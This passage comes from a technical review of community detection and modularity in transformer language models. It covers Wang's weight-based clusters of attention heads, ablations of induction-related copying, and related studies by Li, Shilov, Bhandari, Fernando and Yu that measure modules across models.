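Filan and colleagues clustered each ordinary network once, along with 50 shuffled copies, so the copies took up about 98% of the computing time. For single edges in a transformer, the exact formula for random rotations can replace the copies, and Wang evaluates it from a few small matrices for each pair of heads. On GPT-2 small, the formula and a simulation with 500 rotations agreed to within a tenth of a percentage point on the share of head pairs above or below chance.

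For large models, the formula narrows the possible n-cut of a random copy enough to make simulation almost unnecessary, although it doesn't give the n-cut directly, because clustering searches for the best of many divisions. If the squared coupling coefficients between neurons varied independently around their mean, the eigenvalues after the first would be at least about 1 − 2.83/√n, where n is the number of neurons that each neuron connects to. With 12 clusters, a random copy of GPT-2 small would then have an n-cut between about 10.8 and 11, and a random copy of the 96-layer model between 10.99 and 11. A trained model with an n-cut of 9 would be clearly more clusterable than either copy.

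Stricter references still need simulation, because no simple formula covers a reference that preserves how heavily the model uses each direction of the stream, or one that keeps only the strongest edges. Wang also sampled a few hundred rotations for the embedding and output matrices, because the usual method of picking out exceptional edges assumes that real connections are rare, and nearly every head reads the embedding.

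Fifty copies may be more than necessary. Getting a p-value of 0.02 requires that many, but calculating the percentage gap between a network and its copies requires only the copies' average n-cut. The n-cuts of the ResNet-50 copies had a mean of 4.185 and a standard deviation of 0.001, so a single copy would have been enough to estimate that average. Even with 50 copies, clustering the 96-layer model with absolute values would take about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, less than half a percent of the arithmetic needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

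## What has been measured in language models

Few researchers have computed these scores on language models. Wang's map is the most complete attempt to find communities from the weights alone. Other studies build their graphs from what the model does when it runs, so they can find different communities even with the same clustering algorithm.

### Attention heads, from the weights

Before clustering, Wang compared the coupling between every pair of attention heads with the coupling expected from a random rotation. In GPT-2 small, an average of 89% of pairs across the three kinds of composition differ from chance by more than two standard deviations. This average ranges from 70% to 89% across all seven models, compared with about 5% in untrained models.

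Many of these pairs are coupled more weakly than expected by chance, which Wang calls avoidance. For V-composition in GPT-2 small, 65% of pairs show avoidance and 25% have unusually strong coupling. In Pythia-160m, strong coupling appears within the first thousand training steps, and avoidance appears mostly between steps 1,000 and 4,000. Well-separated modules would produce avoidance, because heads in different modules would use different directions of the residual stream. But Wang doesn't test whether the two heads in such a pair belong to different communities.

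Wang looked for communities in GPT-2 small using only the 1,051 exceptional edges. Two heads are linked if at least one kind of composition between them is an exceptional edge, and the link's weight is the number of kinds that are. The graph has 717 links among 133 of the 144 heads. The Louvain algorithm divided these 133 heads into five communities of 19 to 38 heads, with a modularity Q of 0.283.

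Ten random starts gave similar results. Q ranged from 0.264 to 0.285, and nine of the ten runs found five communities. The adjusted Rand index between the first partition and the other nine averaged 0.84 and was never below 0.67, so most heads were grouped with largely the same heads in each run.

Wang does not compare Q with a reference graph, and the observed value of 0.283 is probably close to what chance would produce. For a random graph with 133 nodes and 717 links, the formula from Guimerà and colleagues gives a Q of about 0.27, and the prediction for large graphs that McDiarmid and Skerman cite gives about 0.30 (calculated for this reference). Neither estimate is exact. Very uneven numbers of links per head lower the chance value, while links that count double or triple raise it. Only a comparison with shuffled copies of this graph could show whether its Q exceeds chance, but the published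 Q is not evidence that the heads are more modular than chance.

The stability of the communities is better evidence, since a random graph usually has many different divisions with almost the same Q. Each community also spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so the communities are not simply groups of layers. The selection rule encourages this by comparing each edge only with others that span the same number of layers, which removes any general preference for nearby layers.

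### Removing a community of heads

The best evidence that these communities are meaningful comes from induction heads, which let a model continue a repeated passage by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. Wang identified the five strongest induction heads of GPT-2 small from their behaviour, and all five were in one community of 30 heads in every run.

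Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again. The first pass is unpredictable, so the fall in loss on the second pass measures copying. Wang then froze each head in the community at its average output, which removes its response to the text but keeps the constant part that later layers may rely on. This eliminated 94.7% of the copying. Freezing five random sets of heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the community, eliminated a median of 1.9% and at most 4.9%.

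The five induction heads account for only part of the effect. Removing them alone eliminated 60.8% of the copying, and removing only the other 25 heads eliminated 72.9%. These figures total more than 100%, so the two groups' contributions overlap. The clustering therefore found heads that matter for copying but that a search for individual induction heads would miss.

The experiment is only half of a double dissociation. Wang removed only this community, because its function was known in advance, so the functions of the other four remain unknown. Removing it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, so the community may do more than copy. With that increase, the model assigned the correct next token about 40% less probability on average (calculated for this reference).

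Wang repeated the test on five other models, using new random sets for GPT-2 small:

| Model | Heads | Heads in community | Copying lost | Random heads, same layers | Random heads outside community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 30 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 184 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 144 | 32 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
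| Pythia-160m | 144 | 25 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 443 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The result is clear for GPT-2 small and medium. The test is uninformative for GPT-Neo, as Wang acknowledges, because removing almost any set of heads stops the copying. In GPT-2 large, removing the community raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so it badly damaged the model's general performance.

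Pythia-2.8B is the hardest case to interpret. Its community contains 443 heads, 43% of the total, and more than half of the heads in 17 of the 32 layers. A random set with the same number of heads in each layer therefore has to include many of the community's own. The random set shared 222 heads with the community, and removing it did almost as much damage as removing the community. But removing 443 of the 581 heads outside the community hardly affected copying. The clustering did separate heads needed for copying from heads that aren't, but a group this large is a poor candidate for a single module.

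### Neurons in the same map

Wang scored the connections between neurons but did not cluster them. GPT-2 small has 2,066 pairs of neurons with a coupling coefficient of at least 0.5, which would almost never occur by chance. Pythia-6.9B has 1,837 such pairs, although it has over 200 times as many possible pairs. On ordinary text, the activity of such pairs has a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs, so these connections reflect how the neurons behave.

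The 2,066 links among 36,864 neurons are too few to form a useful graph, because the average neuron has about 0.11 links (calculated for this reference). Nearly all neurons would be isolated or in tiny fragments, and Q would be close to its maximum for that reason alone.

A test of neurons and heads together shows that weaker connections also contain information. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how strongly they couple to the five induction heads. Removing the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, eliminated 19.5% of the copying, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. Removing the top 100 had almost no effect. If a module for copying includes neurons, it probably includes hundreds, each contributing slightly to the copying.

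### Heads, from weights and activity

Li and colleagues computed two graphs of attention heads, one from weights and one from activity, but looked for communities only in the activity graph. They first removed the part of each head's activity that follows the overall size of the residual stream. All heads in a layer read the same stream, so they would otherwise seem to work together even if they had nothing else in common.

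In GPT-2 small, the activity graph has a modularity Q of 0.176, compared with 0.008 for a model of the same shape with random weights. This shows that training creates communities in the activity, but they may be no clearer than the uneven activity of trained heads would produce anyway. The comparison can't rule this out because a random model differs from a trained one in nearly every respect.

The published procedure is also unclear. Li and colleagues ran Louvain with 16 values of the resolution parameter γ, from 0.5 to 2, and say they kept the division with the highest adjusted Q. At γ = 0.5, putting all the heads into one community gives an adjusted Q of 0.5 (calculated for this reference), so the reported 0.176 must come from a different formula, perhaps the ordinary Q.

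They describe four references, each with 10,000 random versions:

- **Scrambled timing:** each head keeps its own rhythm of activity, but the coordination between heads disappears.
- **Swapped connections:** the activity graph keeps the number of connections at each head, and Louvain clusters it again.
- **Permuted heads:** heads trade places within their layer before the structural graph is computed again.
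- **Permuted labels:** the communities stay fixed, and heads in a known circuit exchange their roles.

Swapping connections would be the right test for Q, but Li and colleagues report no result for it. Permuting whole heads could not replace that test, because it only renames the nodes of the weight graph and leaves Q unchanged. Permuting heads can test only whether the structural and functional graphs match.

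The match between the graphs is weak overall, and it varies with depth differently in each model. In GPT-2 small, the correlation is 0.20 in both the middle and last thirds of the layers. In Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads, it falls from 0.40 in the first third to −0.07 in the last. In Llama-3.1-8B it falls from 0.17 to 0.01. Communities in the weights of late layers may therefore be of little use for predicting which heads are active together.

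Li and colleagues tested whether the activity communities have a function by comparing them with a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small that other researchers had traced. The circuit helps the model complete "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave the keys to" with "Ann". Its heads have seven roles. A measure called purity would be 1 if each role's heads were all in one community. It was 0.81, compared with 0.66 when the roles were shuffled among the heads. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to only about four more heads in the expected place than chance would give (calculated for this reference).

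Wang's weight-based communities also overlap with this circuit. Two of the circuit's three name-mover heads, which copy the name into the answer, were in the same community as the induction heads in all ten runs, but the third never was. The two studies use different measures, so they don't show whether weights or activity recover the circuit better.

Li and colleagues compared the communities in Llama-3.1-8B with groups built into the architecture, which are sets of four heads that share the same key and value matrices. On average, 79.5% of each set was in one community, compared with 68.5% when they shuffled heads within layers. The method can detect this known grouping but is far from recovering it completely.

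### Neuron groups that recur across prompts

The largest search for groups of neurons uses neither weights nor plain correlations in activity. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly affect the same predictions:

1. Run the model on ten million prompts. For each one, estimate how much every feed-forward neuron affects the predicted next token, by multiplying the neuron's activity by the gradient of the prediction.
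2. Keep the five most influential neurons in each layer.
3. Link two neurons if they appear together in these lists much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
4. Find communities with the Leiden algorithm at six resolutions, and keep those with at most 128 neurons.

The Leiden algorithm here maximizes a score called the constant Potts model instead of Q. This score compares connections with a fixed density chosen by the researcher, so the size of the whole graph doesn't affect which small groups merge. This avoids the resolution limit, but the result can't be compared with other networks' Q scores.

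Shilov and colleagues then tested the communities on another ten million prompts. A community counts as necessary if setting its neurons to zero substantially changes the model's prediction. It counts as sufficient if the prediction holds when the researchers set to zero all the other neurons in the same layers, except a few that are among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts. Sufficiency also requires that removing the whole layers changes the prediction, since otherwise the test would be meaningless.

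At least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer for 10.3% of the prompts, in at least four layers for 8.7%, and in at least twelve layers for 3.3%. A community that passes doesn't necessarily explain the whole prediction, because attention and all the other layers remain active.

In a smaller run with one million prompts, real communities passed the test on 9.9% of prompts. Shuffling neurons between communities within each layer lowered this to 2.9%. Some of the success therefore comes from choosing influential neurons, but most depends on which neurons are grouped together.

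One community makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. It consists of six neurons in six layers that contain 86,016 neurons in total. On most prompts that end in "an", removing all six greatly changes the prediction, while keeping only those six and four generally important neurons in these layers preserves it. Removing any one of the six has almost no effect, because the others compensate. Another community, with 42 neurons, helps with multiplication. Without it, the model factorizes 799 as 17 × 43 instead of 17 × 47.

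Most communities have simpler functions. A language model that sorted them by function put 42% under common phrases, such as "each other", 20% under suppressing or promoting particular words, and only 4% under retrieval and computation. Such communities are much smaller than the clusters of thousands of neurons that would result from dividing a model into 12.

The choice of edges mattered a great deal. When Shilov and colleagues selected neurons by activity alone, without gradients, their communities passed the tests on only 2.5 to 2.7% of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled groups. The comparison favours the shuffled groups because their neurons were already chosen with gradients. Even so, the result suggests that neurons that are active together often don't work together. Nobody has run the same tests on communities computed from the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, so it is unknown whether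 they would do better.

### Matrices and stream coordinates as nodes

The link between communities and abilities is weaker when the nodes are larger parts of a model. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, used whole weight matrices as nodes. They pruned three models of the Llama family separately for each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded how much of each matrix survived. They used ChatGPT to list the skills that each question required. Two matrices have a strong edge if they matter for the same skills, so the graph describes behaviour although its nodes are weight matrices.

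The communities of matrices differed in their mix of skills. But when Bhandari and colleagues clustered the skills by the matrices they rely on, the groups matched standard categories such as memory and language hardly better than chance. Fine-tuning only the community linked to a set of skills gave no clear gain in accuracy over fine-tuning a random set of matrices of the same size, and fine-tuning every matrix worked best. These results are evidence against separate functions at the level of matrices, but each matrix contains millions of weights and could contain parts of many modules.

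In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) built a graph whose nodes are the stream's coordinates and whose edges are correlations in activity rather than weights. They tested whether the graph's communities help describe how a small change in the stream before a layer affects the stream after it. In the language model OLMo 3 7B, the communities did this better than random groups of the same sizes.

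The effect was strongest before training, when it appeared in all 32 layers and by a larger margin than in any trained model tested. Communities can therefore reflect a transformer's architecture instead of anything it has learned. Training did add a link between structure and behaviour. In 24 of the 32 layers, coordinates connected to many communities had a larger effect on the layer's output than those connected to few, which was not true of any layer before training.

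### Modules made of directions

A module may also be a set of directions in the residual stream that many components share. Saha and colleagues applied their search for such directions to language models. They trained a transformation to split the model's activity into one part for meaning and one for syntax, using pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different syntax and pairs with the same syntax but different words. The two parts separated clearly, although the same neurons contribute to both.

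This is weaker evidence than their results for recurrent networks, which came from ablation. For language models, they tested whether each part could retrieve sentences with the matching property. Successful retrieval shows that the model's activity contains separable information about meaning and syntax, but not that the model processes the two separately.

Wang removed directions from working models. In GPT-2 small, deleting two of the residual stream's 768 directions at every layer eliminated 92.3% of the copying and raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats. Deleting two random directions eliminated 0.2% of the copying. Wang used the weights to choose directions that many heads use and that contain more information about position than about words.

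Similar deletions stopped most copying in five other models, up to Pythia-6.9B. In the three Pythia models, however, they also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8 to 10 nats, which is severe general damage. Choosing the directions there also required running the model. Still, copying in GPT-2 small depends on a group of 30 heads and on two directions that heads outside the group can also use, so a division of heads or neurons may not fully describe a module.

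### Comparing models of different sizes

The studies that build a graph differ in their nodes and in where their edges come from:

| Study | Nodes | Source of edges | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | attention heads | weights | six, up to Pythia-2.8B |
| Li and colleagues | attention heads | activity, compared with weights | GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Shilov and colleagues | neurons | shared influence on predictions | Llama-3.1-8B |
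| Bhandari and colleagues | weight matrices | pruning and skills | three Llama-family models |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | stream coordinates | activity | Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B, Gemma 4 E4B |

None of these studies clusters neurons across a whole language model using only the weights. Golechha and colleagues clustered neurons by their weights in GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, but they worked on one matrix at a time, mostly to train the models to be more modular.

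None of these studies compares Q or n-cut across model sizes using the same definition. Wang comes closest, finding communities of heads in six models, but reports Q only for GPT-2 small. Q values for the other five would not be directly comparable, because the selection rule produces denser graphs for the larger models. The prediction that McDiarmid and Skerman cite gives a Q of about 0.30 for a random graph as sparse as GPT-2 small's, but only 0.06 to 0.11 for one as dense as Pythia-2.8B's, depending on how many edges share a link (calculated for this reference).

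Wang gives one weight-based measurement for every model, the share of head pairs whose coupling is far from chance. Averaged over the three kinds of composition, this share is 81% in Pythia-160m, 70% in Pythia-2.8B and 76% in Pythia-6.9B (calculated for this reference), with no steady trend by model size. It counts significant pairs but doesn't measure how strong their coupling is or whether they form groups.

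Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, use the same modularity score for three sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters). They divide neurons and texts into modules at the same time, so that each module's neurons are especially active on its own texts. The score multiplies the average of this activity by a balance term, which is high when the modules have similar sizes.

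With five modules, the score rises from 31.4 in the smallest model to 56.9 in the middle one. But the balance term uses the number of neurons in each module, so it grows with the model. This term rises by 58%, the same as the number of feed-forward neurons (calculated for this reference), while activity within modules rises by only 15%.

Yu and colleagues also scored modules from k-means clustering. With ten modules, the activity part is 0.64 in the smallest model, 0.75 in the middle one and 0.64 in the largest. The combined score still increases with size, from 5.7 to 12.9 to 13.1.
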